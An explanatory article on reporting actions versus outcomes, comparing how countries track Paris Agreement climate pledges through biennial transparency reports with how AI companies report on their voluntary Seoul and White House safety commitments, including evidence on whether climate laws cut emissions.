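# Reporting actions or outcomes: how climate pledges and AI safety commitments are tracked

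## What is the difference between reporting actions and reporting outcomes?

Governments that make climate pledges and artificial intelligence (AI) companies that make safety pledges can report their progress in two ways. An action report covers what the pledger did, and an outcome report covers what changed in the world. For example, a country could report that its parliament adopted a building code requiring thicker insulation in every new home, or it could report how many million tonnes of greenhouse gas it emitted last year. Readers can't learn about the country's emissions from the first report or about the government's actions from the second.

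Some climate pledges promise actions, while others promise outcomes. *NDC Progress Indicators* (Wartmann, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for officials who write climate reports, collects examples from around the world. Fiji plans to promote the enforcement of building codes for critical facilities and public assets, and the guide lists no unit of measurement for that target. Argentina pledged to limit its net emissions in 2030 to 359 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

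### The chain from input to impact

People who evaluate public programmes have a standard way of sorting such reports. They treat a programme as a chain in which resources make work possible, the work delivers something, and what it delivers brings about change. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) sets out this chain for charities. The definitions below follow OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for aid agencies, except for the definition of "activity", which comes from World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*.

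| Link | Meaning | Example: a building code that requires insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, people, materials and institutions that the programme uses | Officials' salaries, engineers' advice |
| Activity | Work that turns the inputs into outputs | Drafting the code, training inspectors |
| Output | Products and services that result from the programme | A code in force, with inspectors to check it |
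| Outcome | Short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs | Better-insulated homes, less fuel burned, fewer tonnes emitted |
| Impact | Higher-level or longer-term effects | Less warming than there would otherwise have been |

An action report covers the top three rows and an outcome report the bottom two. The two differ in how much control the team running the programme has over what is reported. Outputs, in the OECD/IsDB definition, are within that team's control and attributable to it. Wartmann and colleagues draw the same distinction for climate policy, using a city's buses as their example. The number of electric buses in the fleet is an output because the transport authority can buy them, while cleaner air is an outcome because it also depends on what everyone else drives and burns.

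The distinction is less sharp than it looks in the table. In their examples, Wartmann and colleagues class lower fossil fuel consumption as an *output* of an efficiency programme for factories but an *outcome* of putting solar panels on roofs. "Outcome" seems the better label in both cases, since no ministry decides how much fuel a factory burns.

Strictly, an outcome is an effect of the programme, but a country's total emissions also depend on other things, including the weather, the price of gas and the state of the economy. The total becomes evidence about a pledge only when someone compares it with a baseline, which may be a past year or a projection of emissions without any action. Even then, the comparison shows that something changed without showing what caused it.

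### Pledge and review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses a system that treaty scholars call pledge and review. Each country chooses the type of target and level of ambition for its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Every two years, it must submit a biennial transparency report (BTR) on its emissions and progress, under rules known as the enhanced transparency framework. Technical experts then check whether the report follows the rules, but they do not judge whether the pledge was good enough. Other governments can also ask questions.

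The system is still young. By February 2026, countries had submitted 129 first reports, according to *Transparency Outlook*, a briefing by UN climate secretariat official Jigme (2026). The second round is due by 31 December 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

A country that misses its Paris Agreement target faces no penalty. In UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, the committee reaffirms its "non-adversarial and non-punitive nature". That leaves only reputation to hold countries to their targets. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes how this can fail. Governments can pledge little and rely on the efforts of others, and they may hesitate to criticise another country's failure for fear of drawing attention to their own. The argument for the arrangement is that it got nearly every country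 to join. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had binding targets that countries negotiated collectively, and the United States never ratified it.

Voluntary AI commitments are structured similarly. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Most of the eight are actions, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") and protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that someone stealing a model would want. The companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

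The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 more closely resemble the Paris Agreement. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set its own thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to publish a safety framework built around them. Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep risks below those thresholds. So companies, like countries, choose their own targets and write their own reports, and the commitments carry no penalty for failure. Eight of the twenty had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

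The Seoul text has three headings that begin with the word "Outcome", but this does not mean that the companies promise to report outcomes. Under those headings, they commit to identifying and managing risks, being accountable and being transparent. An evaluator would classify nearly all of these commitments as activities and outputs. The exception is the promise to keep risk below a threshold, which concerns the state of the world, or at least an estimate of it.

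The Seoul commitments differ from the Paris Agreement in two important ways. Under Paris, governments must fill in common tables and outside experts review their reports, whereas the Seoul signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence. Countries can also report emissions in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while AI developers have no agreed unit of harm or risk.

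Several writers have compared AI governance to climate agreements, though not all of them admire the Paris model. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, argued for it in *What AI Governance Demands* (July 2026). The version republished by Pearls and Irritations, *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, proposes voluntary commitments with regular updates, but adds testing and verification borrowed from nuclear arms control because trust between the United States and China is weak. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) treats the climate talks as a warning, since it took 21 annual conferences to produce a "meager pact" with non-binding targets. Perlo thinks AI is moving too fast for a similar delay and wants negotiators to start on binding agreements now, but concedes that the analogy is imperfect because a few countries control the most advanced AI, while almost every country emits greenhouse gases.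 Harvard International Review notes that the United Nations has also likened AI to climate change, on the narrower point that the burdens fall unevenly and poorer countries need help.

Most of this debate concerns whether commitments should be binding and who should verify them. There is much less discussion of what the reports should contain, although Palacio does ask for ways to assess the "credibility and impact" of commitments. A binding duty to report would not settle their contents, because a company could fully comply by listing only its actions.

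### What an AI developer can report

A developer can report three things: the safeguards it has implemented, its models' capabilities and its estimates of risk. In the Seoul text, the signatories say they may define thresholds by any of the three.

Safeguards are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent harm. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes security measures, which stop unauthorised people from accessing the model weights, from deployment measures, which stop users from exploiting a model's dangerous capabilities. A report that such measures are in place is an action report and corresponds to the building code.

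Demonstrated risk reduction, at the other end, is evidence that the developer's actions made some harm less likely or less severe than a stated baseline. The climate equivalent would be a country showing that its emissions fell because of its own policies. This is a lot to ask, and the hardest part is showing that the developer's actions caused the reduction.

Evaluation results fall between actions and outcomes. An evaluation is a test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined person can make it do despite its safeguards. Running the test is an activity entirely up to the developer, but an honest tester cannot decide the score. The score carries information about the model that a list of safeguards lacks, but it describes the model under test conditions and does not measure harm caused or prevented outside the laboratory. In the building example, the nearest equivalent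 is an engineer measuring how much heat escapes through a finished wall. That is better evidence than the existence of the code, but the heating bill also depends on other things, such as whether the family leaves the windows open.

Some test results are much closer to the outcome than others. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a model's ability to answer biology questions does not show that it could help a non-expert build a biological weapon. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's proposal for a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could do so. A report would list both the quiz and the trial as "evaluation results", though the trial is much closer to the harm that people fear. Neither could prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, for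 the view that evaluations cannot currently certify safety, partly because nobody can list in advance every way a system might do damage.

### The basic trade-off

The main argument for reporting actions is that a government controls them, so it is fair to hold it to them. An outsider can also usually check quickly whether the government acted, for example by looking for a law on the statute book. Such checks work only for specific actions. Before anyone can check whether Fiji "promoted" the enforcement of its codes, somebody has to define what counts as promoting it. The weakness of reporting actions is that an action may achieve nothing. Builders can ignore a code, and inspectors can fail to turn up. A filter against dangerous requests can be in place even if a clever user can get round it.

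People ultimately care about outcomes, but outcomes arrive late. Nobody can tell whether Argentina has met its 2030 limit until that year's emissions have been counted. Outcomes also depend on luck and on other people. Argentina's limit is only about 5 million tonnes, or a little over 1 per cent, below its 2016 emissions, and a bad recession could cut emissions by that much without any climate policy. Economic growth can also make results look better. India has promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2030, and Wartmann and colleagues warn that a country might meet this type of target with little climate action if its economy grows fast enough. A government can also pass excellent laws and still see emissions rise because a drought has emptied the reservoirs behind its hydroelectric dams.

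For AI the problem of luck is worse, because the harms the Seoul signatories had in mind are severe and, one hopes, rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. Even the careless developer will get through a year without one 95 times in 100, so a single year without a catastrophe is little evidence that a developer is careful. By the time there are enough years of data to distinguish the two, the catastrophe may already have happened.

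That is a strong reason not to wait for outcomes alone. Wartmann and colleagues suggest measuring several steps in the chain at once (electric buses, air quality, public health), since any one indicator may give an incomplete picture. An indicator here is a quantity or description, fixed in advance, that people compare over time to judge progress. The OECD/IsDB definition comes with a caution that an indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation even when measured accurately.

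The approximation does little damage as long as nobody gains by exploiting it. Once money or reputation depends on the figure, people have a reason to game it, which means improving the reported figure without improving what it is meant to stand for. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, worried about plague, paid residents a bounty for every rat's tail they handed in. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but officials then noticed live rats without tails in the city. People were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed, and some had begun to farm rats for the bounty. Paying for whole carcasses would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but not from farming them. To detect the farming, officials would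 have needed to count the rats still alive in the sewers.

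## What do countries report on their climate pledges?

A biennial transparency report covers both outcomes and actions. For outcomes, it gives an inventory of the greenhouse gases that the country emitted and those that its forests and soils absorbed. For actions, it lists the policies through which the government plans to carry out its pledge. It also reports progress towards the pledge, using measures that each country chooses for itself.

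The rules are in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, the annex to a decision (18/CMA.1) that governments adopted in December 2018. UNFCCC stands for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind the Paris Agreement, and also refers to the treaty's secretariat. Under the annex, countries "shall" report their emissions and progress, which makes this reporting mandatory, and "should" report how they are adapting to a changing climate, which is encouraged but not required. The least developed countries and small island states can leave out any of this information. Other developing countries that lack the capacity to meet certain requirements may claim "flexibility" to follow a lighter version, and each decides for itself whether it qualifies.

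Countries have the least choice in how they report the inventory. Every country has to follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and estimate how uncertain its totals are. If it improves a method, it has to recalculate the earlier years, so that a change in method isn't mistaken for a change in emissions. The figures run from 1990 to a year no more than two years before the report, although countries using flexibility may start later and stop three years before it. A country with no figure for a source of emissions has to enter a code, such as NE for "not estimated", and give a reason.

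### How a country tracks its own pledge

A country first describes its target, giving its type, the year it applies to, the gases and sectors it covers and its baseline. It then picks one or more indicators, which must be relevant to the pledge and "may be either qualitative or quantitative". The annex's examples include net emissions, hectares of reforestation, the share of renewable energy and qualitative indicators for a particular policy. A country can therefore satisfy the rule with an indicator that describes either what the government did or what happened to emissions.

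Next, the country gives the indicator's value at the starting point and in each reporting year, and compares the latest value with the first. It also has to explain how it calculated the figures and how the indicator relates to the pledge. All of this goes into a common table called the structured summary. The table gives reports the same format, but readers still can't compare one country's figures in tonnes with another's in hectares.

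When the pledge period ends, the country must assess whether it met its target. For a 2030 target, this will usually happen in the report due at the end of 2032, because inventories can run two years behind. A developing country that uses the three-year allowance might not make this assessment until 2034.

The rule on indicators probably couldn't be much stricter while countries choose their own type of target. Net emissions, for example, would be an odd measure of a promise to plant trees. Most countries must also report an emissions inventory, so a flattering indicator can't conceal their emissions altogether. But a country can still leave its emissions out of the comparison it uses to judge its own pledge.

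### Three countries, three indicators

UNFCCC's *Compilation of Examples of Indicators for Adaptation and Mitigation Component* (2026) is a reference for officials in developing countries who write these reports. It reproduces entries from the first round. The three below come from different points on the chain from input to impact.

| | European Union | Guyana | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Annual net emissions | Share of forestry staff in field monitoring | Installed wind and solar capacity |
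| Starting point | 4,699 million tonnes (1990) | 50% | None given |
| Latest figure | 3,205 million tonnes (2022) | 50% | About 1,280 gigawatts (October 2024) |
| Target | 2,115 million tonnes (2030) | 50% (2025) | 1,200 gigawatts (2030) |
| Reported progress | 31.8% below 1990 | On track | Achieved ahead of schedule |
| Link in the chain | Outcome | Input | Output |

The EU promised to cut its net emissions by at least 55 per cent between 1990 and 2030 without buying credits from abroad. The only indicator it reports is in the same unit as the target, so anyone can calculate its progress. By 2022 emissions were 31.8 per cent below the 1990 level. Over those 32 years the EU cut its emissions by an average of 47 million tonnes a year. To reach the target, it would need to cut about 136 million tonnes a year from 2022 to 2030, almost three times as much. The EU's entry doesn't give these averages,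 but readers can calculate them from its figures.

Guyana's forestry pledge is to continue and improve sustainable forest management. One of its six indicators is the percentage of forestry staff who work in field monitoring, which includes checking that logging is legal. That share stayed at 50 per cent, and the government reported being on track towards both "continuation and improvement". A constant share could at best be evidence of continuation. Guyana states its assumption that the share is "a reliable proxy for overall forest management effectiveness". But the share could stay the same even if the forest were being damaged because monitors were badly trained or short of fuel for their vehicles.

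Guyana also reports its number of monitoring staff, which the compilation lists as 194 for 2016 and 209 for 2025. These dates seem to be mixed up. The compilation also lists fossil energy use as 48,391 terajoules for 2016 and 44,720 for 2025, but Guyana's commentary describes a rise of 8.2 per cent between 2016 and 2022. The numbers fit that description only if 44,720 is the figure for 2016 and 48,391 the figure for 2022. If the staff numbers have the same problem, Guyana went from 209 monitors to 194 while the share held steady at half. Guyana reported that some of its other indicators also worsened. Its renewable energy supply fell, largely because the country produced less sugarcane, the source of much of its biomass fuel.

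China has several targets for 2030 and reports on each. By October 2024, it had passed its targets for wind and solar capacity and for the volume of wood in its forests. Non-fossil sources supplied 17.9 per cent of its energy, against a target of around 25 per cent. Its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output were 50.9 per cent below the 2005 level in 2021, against a target of more than 65 per cent. China also promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030, and according to its latest inventory they had not yet peaked.

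None of this puts China in breach of its pledge, because it has until 2030 to reach the peak. The inventory also ends in 2021, while the capacity figure is from 2024. Still, each indicator alone would give readers a very different impression. Capacity is the power that the turbines and panels could supply at full output. A country can add a lot of capacity and still burn more coal that year if electricity demand grows fast enough. Reporting both indicators, as China did, is more informative than reporting only one.

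China's report gives two different capacity figures. The cell for the "most recent information" contains 535 gigawatts, while 1,280 gigawatts appears only in the accompanying comment on progress. The first figure would put China 45 per cent of the way to its target, and the second would put it 7 per cent above the target. The 535 figure is undated, though most of the figures around it are from 2020.

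### The list of policies

The action report is a table of policies and measures. For each one, the country lists the name, description, objectives, type of instrument, sectors and gases affected, starting year and body in charge. The country also classes each policy as planned, adopted or implemented. For example, a building code is planned while ministers are drafting it, adopted once parliament has passed it and implemented once it is in force.

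The UNFCCC rules are less strict about reporting whether policies worked. Each country "shall provide, to the extent possible", estimates of the emission reductions it expects from a policy and those the policy has already achieved. It has to describe its methods "to the extent available". Developing countries that claim flexibility are only encouraged to provide estimates. This leniency is reasonable, because estimating achieved reductions requires a comparison with a world in which the policy never existed, and many governments have neither the data nor the analysts to make one. But a country can therefore fill in nine columns for every policy without indicating whether any of those policies lowered emissions.

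Countries should also identify policies they have dropped since the previous report and explain why. This is a recommendation, so a country can leave a dropped policy out of its report without breaking a binding rule.

### Projections, which mostly don't count

Countries must also project their emissions at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five, unless they use flexibility. The compulsory projection, called "with measures", includes the policies that a country has implemented or adopted. A country may add a second projection that includes planned policies and a third that excludes all policies.

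These projections show whether a country is likely to reach its target, which a comparison with the starting point can't. The EU's own figures showed progress, but its projection for 2030 in the UNFCCC compilation was 2,281 million tonnes. That would be 51.5 per cent below the 1990 level, missing the target of 55 per cent by about 167 million tonnes.

Paragraph 93 of the annex, however, says that projections "shall not be used to assess progress" towards a pledge. The exception is a pledge that uses a projection as its baseline, such as Thailand's promise to emit at least 30 per cent less in 2030 than the 555 million tonnes it had projected. The annex gives little explanation beyond calling projections "indicative". One defence of the rule is that projections depend on guesses about economic growth and fuel prices, so a government that guessed cautiously would look worse than one that guessed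 optimistically. But the rule also limits the official assessment to past progress. People outside the process can still compare a country's projections with its pledge.

### What the reviewers may not judge

After a country submits its report, a team of technical experts reviews it. Governments and international organisations nominate the experts, who work in a personal capacity. Each team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team normally visits the country to review its first report and the report that covers the end of its pledge. It sends its questions in advance, drafts its findings within two months of the review week and usually gives the country a month to comment. The process should take no more than a year, and the final review is public.

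The reviewers check the report against the annex. If a country has failed to do something that it "shall" do, they make a "recommendation", and for weaker provisions they offer an "encouragement". They also consider how the country is implementing and achieving its pledge. Paragraph 149 limits how far they can take this. It forbids them to make political judgments, and it also forbids them to review:

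- whether the pledge is adequate or appropriate
- whether the indicators are adequate or appropriate
- whether the country's domestic actions are adequate
- whether the support that it gives to other countries is adequate
- whether a developing country that claims flexibility really needs it.

A reviewer looking at Guyana's staffing indicator, for example, could recommend that Guyana explain how the indicator relates to its pledge if it had not done so, and could ask for a correction if two tables gave different staff numbers. But the reviewer could not write that a staffing ratio is a poor measure of how well a country looks after its forests, or that a target equal to the starting level requires no improvement. A reviewer also could not tell another country that its long list of policies was too weak to meet its target, because that would be a judgment on domestic actions.

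The review is still useful. Outcome reports depend on inventories that contain thousands of estimates, and a team that finds a missing source of emissions or an unexplained recalculation makes the outcome figures more reliable. The restrictions probably also made the system acceptable to governments. The annex describes the review as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty, and some governments might have refused to let in foreign experts with the power to grade their policies. Still, the experts who examine each report most closely are not allowed to comment on whether it measures the right thing.

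Other governments have more freedom than the expert reviewers. After the expert review, each country goes through a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which any other government may send it written questions through an online platform. The country answers in writing, then gives a presentation at a UN session and takes more questions. Observers can attend, and the secretariat publishes the questions, the answers and a recording. The UNFCCC rules don't list any forbidden judgments for this stage, though a country can reply that a written question is out of scope. If a country is more than a year late with its report, the secretariat still arranges for it to take part.

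### What the first reports contained

UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) compiles the 101 first reports submitted by 15 April 2025. They contain data up to 2022 and come from countries that produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions.

Ninety-one countries listed a total of 4,816 policies, but for most of them they gave no estimate of the effect.

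| Policies in the first reports | Number | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 4,816 | 100% |
| Implemented | About 3,630 | 75.3% |
| With any estimate of emission reductions | 2,122 | 44% |
| With an estimate of reductions already achieved | 655 | 14% |

Countries had adopted but not yet implemented another 13.6 per cent of the 4,816 policies, and the remaining 11.1 per cent were planned. Even if all 655 policies with an estimate of achieved reductions had been implemented, more than four-fifths of the implemented policies would lack such an estimate. A policy without an estimate has not necessarily failed. For another 272 policies, countries had included the effect in a different policy's estimate, and 14 countries used flexibility to leave out estimates for 244 more. The effects of some policies, such as framework laws and research programmes, are too indirect to estimate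 convincingly.

The total number of policies is not very informative. A country with 200 entries may be doing less than one with 20, because entries range from national carbon taxes, such as Colombia's, to grants for solar panels on apartment buildings, and each counts as one.

Estimates from 46 countries put the combined emission reductions from 1,345 policies at 7.2 billion tonnes in 2030. The secretariat warns against subtracting this total from today's emissions, because many estimates compare a policy with a hypothetical baseline. That baseline may describe market conditions from decades earlier, in which case some of the reduction counted for 2030 has already happened.

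The inventories show that emissions rose while countries were putting these policies in place. In the 81 countries with comparable data, they grew from 31.7 billion tonnes in 2005 to 36.6 billion in 2021, or 15.6 per cent, before counting what forests and land absorbed. The secretariat attributes the rise mainly to economic and population growth, and says that climate policies kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. Inventories alone can't establish whether the policies had that effect.

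The UNFCCC secretariat sorted 79 pledges by the indicators that countries had chosen, counting the joint pledge of the EU and its 27 member states as one. Sixty-five set targets purely in terms of greenhouse gases, and only two consisted purely of policies and actions or their side benefits. The other 12 combined several targets, which could concern emissions, renewable energy or forests. Most countries therefore promised an outcome, although the rules allow pledges that consist only of actions.

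The secretariat found progress on 50 of the 79 pledges. Those 50 cover 58.6 per cent of global emissions in 2020. Another 10 pledges needed more effort, and 8 had some indicators on track and others not. The secretariat could not assess the remaining 11 because information was missing or inconsistent.

In most cases, "progress" means only that the latest value was closer to the target than the starting value was, however small the movement. But 19 of the 50 countries had only to stay below a projected baseline. The evidence is limited, because most countries could report on just two years of their pledge, 2021 and 2022, when emissions were fluctuating because of the pandemic and the recovery from it. Some reported on only one year. Twenty of the 79 submissions had no structured summary or a blank one, so the secretariat had to search the text of those reports for the numbers.

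Sixty countries tracked their pledge with a single indicator. The other 19 used between 2 and 37 each, which brought the total to 248. Most countries therefore fell short of Wartmann and colleagues' recommendation to measure several steps in the chain. But the number of indicators is a poor guide to the quality of a report. For example, the EU's only indicator measures exactly what the EU promised, whereas two of Guyana's six indicators count forestry staff.

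The secretariat could include projections for 2030 from only 30 countries, again counting the EU as one, and these accounted for less than a third of global emissions. With the policies they had implemented or adopted, the 30 together expected to emit 8.0 per cent less in 2030 than in 2020. With planned policies as well, they expected to emit 11.5 per cent less.

Many of these gaps probably come from a lack of capacity rather than evasion. Of the 66 developing countries that submitted a report, 47 used at least one flexibility provision, and many described shortages of data and trained staff. But reviewers are not allowed to question a claim of flexibility, so outsiders have no official way to tell whether a country cannot produce a figure or would prefer not to.

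### The second round

On 20 May 2026, the UNFCCC submissions page showed national inventories from 37 countries and the EU, but no complete second reports. Most of the inventories came from Europe. Countries may submit the inventory separately, and they still had seven months to finish the rest before the 31 December deadline. The outcome figures therefore arrived before the lists of policies.

Some countries have yet to finish the first round. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, counts 140 first reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries that had entered the multilateral stage. It also mentions a newer synthesis of the first reports, from 2026. Three UNFCCC reports published in October 2026 described overall progress towards national targets as "substantially insufficient", according to Sustainability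 Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026).

The Antalya conference does not appear to have changed the reporting rules. A draft decision would have urged countries to submit their reports on time, but governments never adopted it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They also report that governments failed to agree on guidance about the features of climate pledges, and that this guidance is back on the agenda for the next session. UN climate chief Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, lists the main decisions that passed, including those on adaptation, finance and technology, and mentions no change to how countries report on their pledges.

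The rules could still change fairly soon, because the 2018 decision requires a first review of them by 2028. The secretariat has started to collect complaints and suggestions. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) compiles what countries had said by May 2026 about the difficulty of preparing their reports. If governments want reviewers to be able to comment on a country's choice of indicators, they could use the 2028 review to make that change, about four years before most countries have to report whether they met their 2030 targets.

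## Do adopted climate policies lead to lower emissions?

Adopted climate policies lower emissions on average, but the number of policies a country has adopted poorly predicts how much its emissions will fall. The first biennial transparency reports list 4,816 policies, but most have no estimate of their effect, so the reports can't establish whether policies lower emissions. Studies that compare many countries over many years provide better evidence.

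Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, estimated the average effect of passing one more climate law. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, instead searched for large, sudden falls in emissions and then looked for policies that might explain them.

| | Average effect per law | Search for large falls |
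|---|---|---|
| Countries | 133 | 41 |
| Emissions data | 1999–2016 | 2000–2020 |
| Policies | 1,092 laws and executive orders | About 1,500 policies adopted or tightened |
| Outcome | Carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, whole country | Carbon dioxide from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, each separately |
| Result | Each law cuts the outcome by 0.78% in its first three years and 1.79% after that | 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%, of which 63 came close in time to a policy |

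### How researchers rule out other causes

If emissions fall the year after a parliament passes a climate law, the cause could be the law, a recession, a mild winter or cheaper solar panels. Eskander and Fankhauser separated these with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(emissions ÷ GDP) = a + b₁ × (laws from the past three years) + b₂ × (older laws) + controls + country effect + year effect + error

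The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as how sunny they are. The year effect removes whatever affects all countries alike, including the falling cost of clean technology and, by the same logic, the world oil price. The controls cover income per person, imports, the size of the service sector, unusual temperatures and the business cycle. The business cycle matters because emissions swing more than output does, so the equation's measure, emissions per unit of output, falls in a recession even without a new law.

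The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure the link between a country's stock of laws and its emissions after allowing for all of these. Their estimates were −0.0078 and −0.0179, which correspond to the percentages in the table. For greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, the long-term effect was about a third as large.

The method could overstate how much climate laws reduce emissions. If voters in one country become more worried about the climate, they may buy smaller cars and also elect a government that passes more climate laws. The regression estimate would then attribute the emissions cuts from smaller cars to the laws. Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the variety of the laws and the time lags make a spurious correlation unlikely, but neither would rule out a common cause of this kind.

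Stechemesser and colleagues used a version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one country with the change in a control group over the same period. An algorithm tested every country and year as a possible turning point and picked out falls in emissions that economic growth, population, weather and the country's own trend could not explain. The researchers then checked a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for policies that a government had adopted or tightened within a two-year interval around each fall. Researchers normally choose a policy first and then test it, but starting with the falls stopped this team from testing only famous policies.

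The study's weaker step is matching falls in emissions to policies. The database contains about nine policies per sector per country over 25 years, or about one every three years, so many dates picked at random would also be close to a policy. The study is good evidence that the 69 falls happened and that growth and weather don't explain them, but less good evidence about which policy was responsible.

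Emissions from British power stations, for example, dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016, after the government introduced a minimum carbon price in 2013. Earlier research attributed most of the drop to the carbon price. But Stechemesser and colleagues point out that the government had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewable energy and announced the end of coal power.

This is also why a government's own estimate of a single policy's effect is usually weaker evidence. If British officials had evaluated only the carbon price, by comparing actual emissions with a projection, they could have credited it with the whole drop, and colleagues closing coal plants could have claimed the same reductions. A ministry typically has only one country to study and no control group, and it benefits from choosing a baseline that makes its policy look more effective. Forecasts also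 depend on assumptions about how many people will comply.

Official estimates still have some advantages. Officials may know exactly how many boilers a subsidy replaced, and can use that number to estimate an effect too small to show up in national emissions. Comparing households that got the subsidy with similar ones that didn't could provide very good evidence.

### Sixty-three successes out of 1,500?

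Anthropocene Magazine's *Most climate policies flop* (2024) is one reading of the search for large falls. The search counted 63 falls in emissions, and 70 per cent of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies, so the 4 per cent obtained by dividing 63 by 1,500 isn't the share of climate policies that work.

The search also could not detect small effects, as Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge. A sector's emissions had to fall by at least 4.5 to 13 per cent, depending on the case, for the search to detect the change. A law with the average long-term effect of 1.79 per cent would usually be too small to detect, unless most of its effect came in one sector. The search could also miss a policy that works gradually, because its effect could look like part of the country's trend, and one that every country adopts at the same time, because it would lower emissions in the control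 group too. The researchers also acknowledge that they only control for international policies, such as those of the EU.

The small effects of individual laws can add up. Eskander and Fankhauser's estimate implies that a country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about 16 per cent less carbon dioxide per unit of output than it would without them.

However, an average can hide many failures. If nine out of ten laws do nothing and the tenth cuts emissions per unit of output by 18 per cent, the average cut is 1.8 per cent per law, the same as if each law had achieved 1.8 per cent. Both studies' findings could therefore be true if many policies achieve little, some help a bit and a few combinations make a big difference.

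Eskander and Fankhauser found signs of this unevenness when they separated acts of parliament from executive orders, which governments issue without a parliamentary vote. Each older act lowered emissions per unit of output by about 2.5 per cent. The estimate for executive orders was 0.3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 60 per cent of the entries in their database were executive orders, so a simple count of policies would mostly count the kind with no detectable effect.

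They also estimated that all the laws together cut global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, or about 15 per cent. The estimated total reduction from 1999 to 2016 was 37.7 billion tonnes, and other versions of the model gave between 27 and 39 billion. These totals depend on the average effect being causal, so they are less certain than the range suggests.

Emissions could keep rising despite savings on this scale, because the laws offset only about a third of the global growth in carbon dioxide emissions since 1999. In the EU and OECD countries, they were enough to hold emissions at their 1999 level. For the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, climatechange.ie's *G7 climate laws ‘cut emissions by 1.3bn tonnes in 2019’* uses the same model and attributes 1.3 billion tonnes of a 1.5-billion-tonne fall in emissions between 1999 and 2019 to climate policy. So the growth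 in emissions in the first transparency reports doesn't show that the listed policies failed.

### Weak pledges and missing policies

A country can fall short by pledging too little or by failing to do what it pledged. Climate analysts call the first problem the ambition gap, which is the difference between what countries have pledged and what the temperature goal requires. They call the second the implementation gap, which is the difference between the pledges and what current policies will deliver. The EU's projected shortfall of 3.5 percentage points against its 2030 target is an implementation gap.

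The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates both gaps for the world every year. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies, has similar figures. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

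On these figures, the implementation gap is only 0.1 to 0.2°C, while the ambition gap, measured against the 1.5°C goal, is 1.1°C. The emissions figures also show a large ambition gap. According to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), fully implemented pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after decades above it, requires a 45 per cent cut on UNEP's lowest remaining pathway.

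A country can close its implementation gap by pledging little, so a small gap is not necessarily good news. Climate Action Tracker adjusts for this by using the emissions it expects from current policies whenever a country's target would allow higher emissions. Without this adjustment, its projection for the targets would show more warming and the implementation gap would look even smaller.

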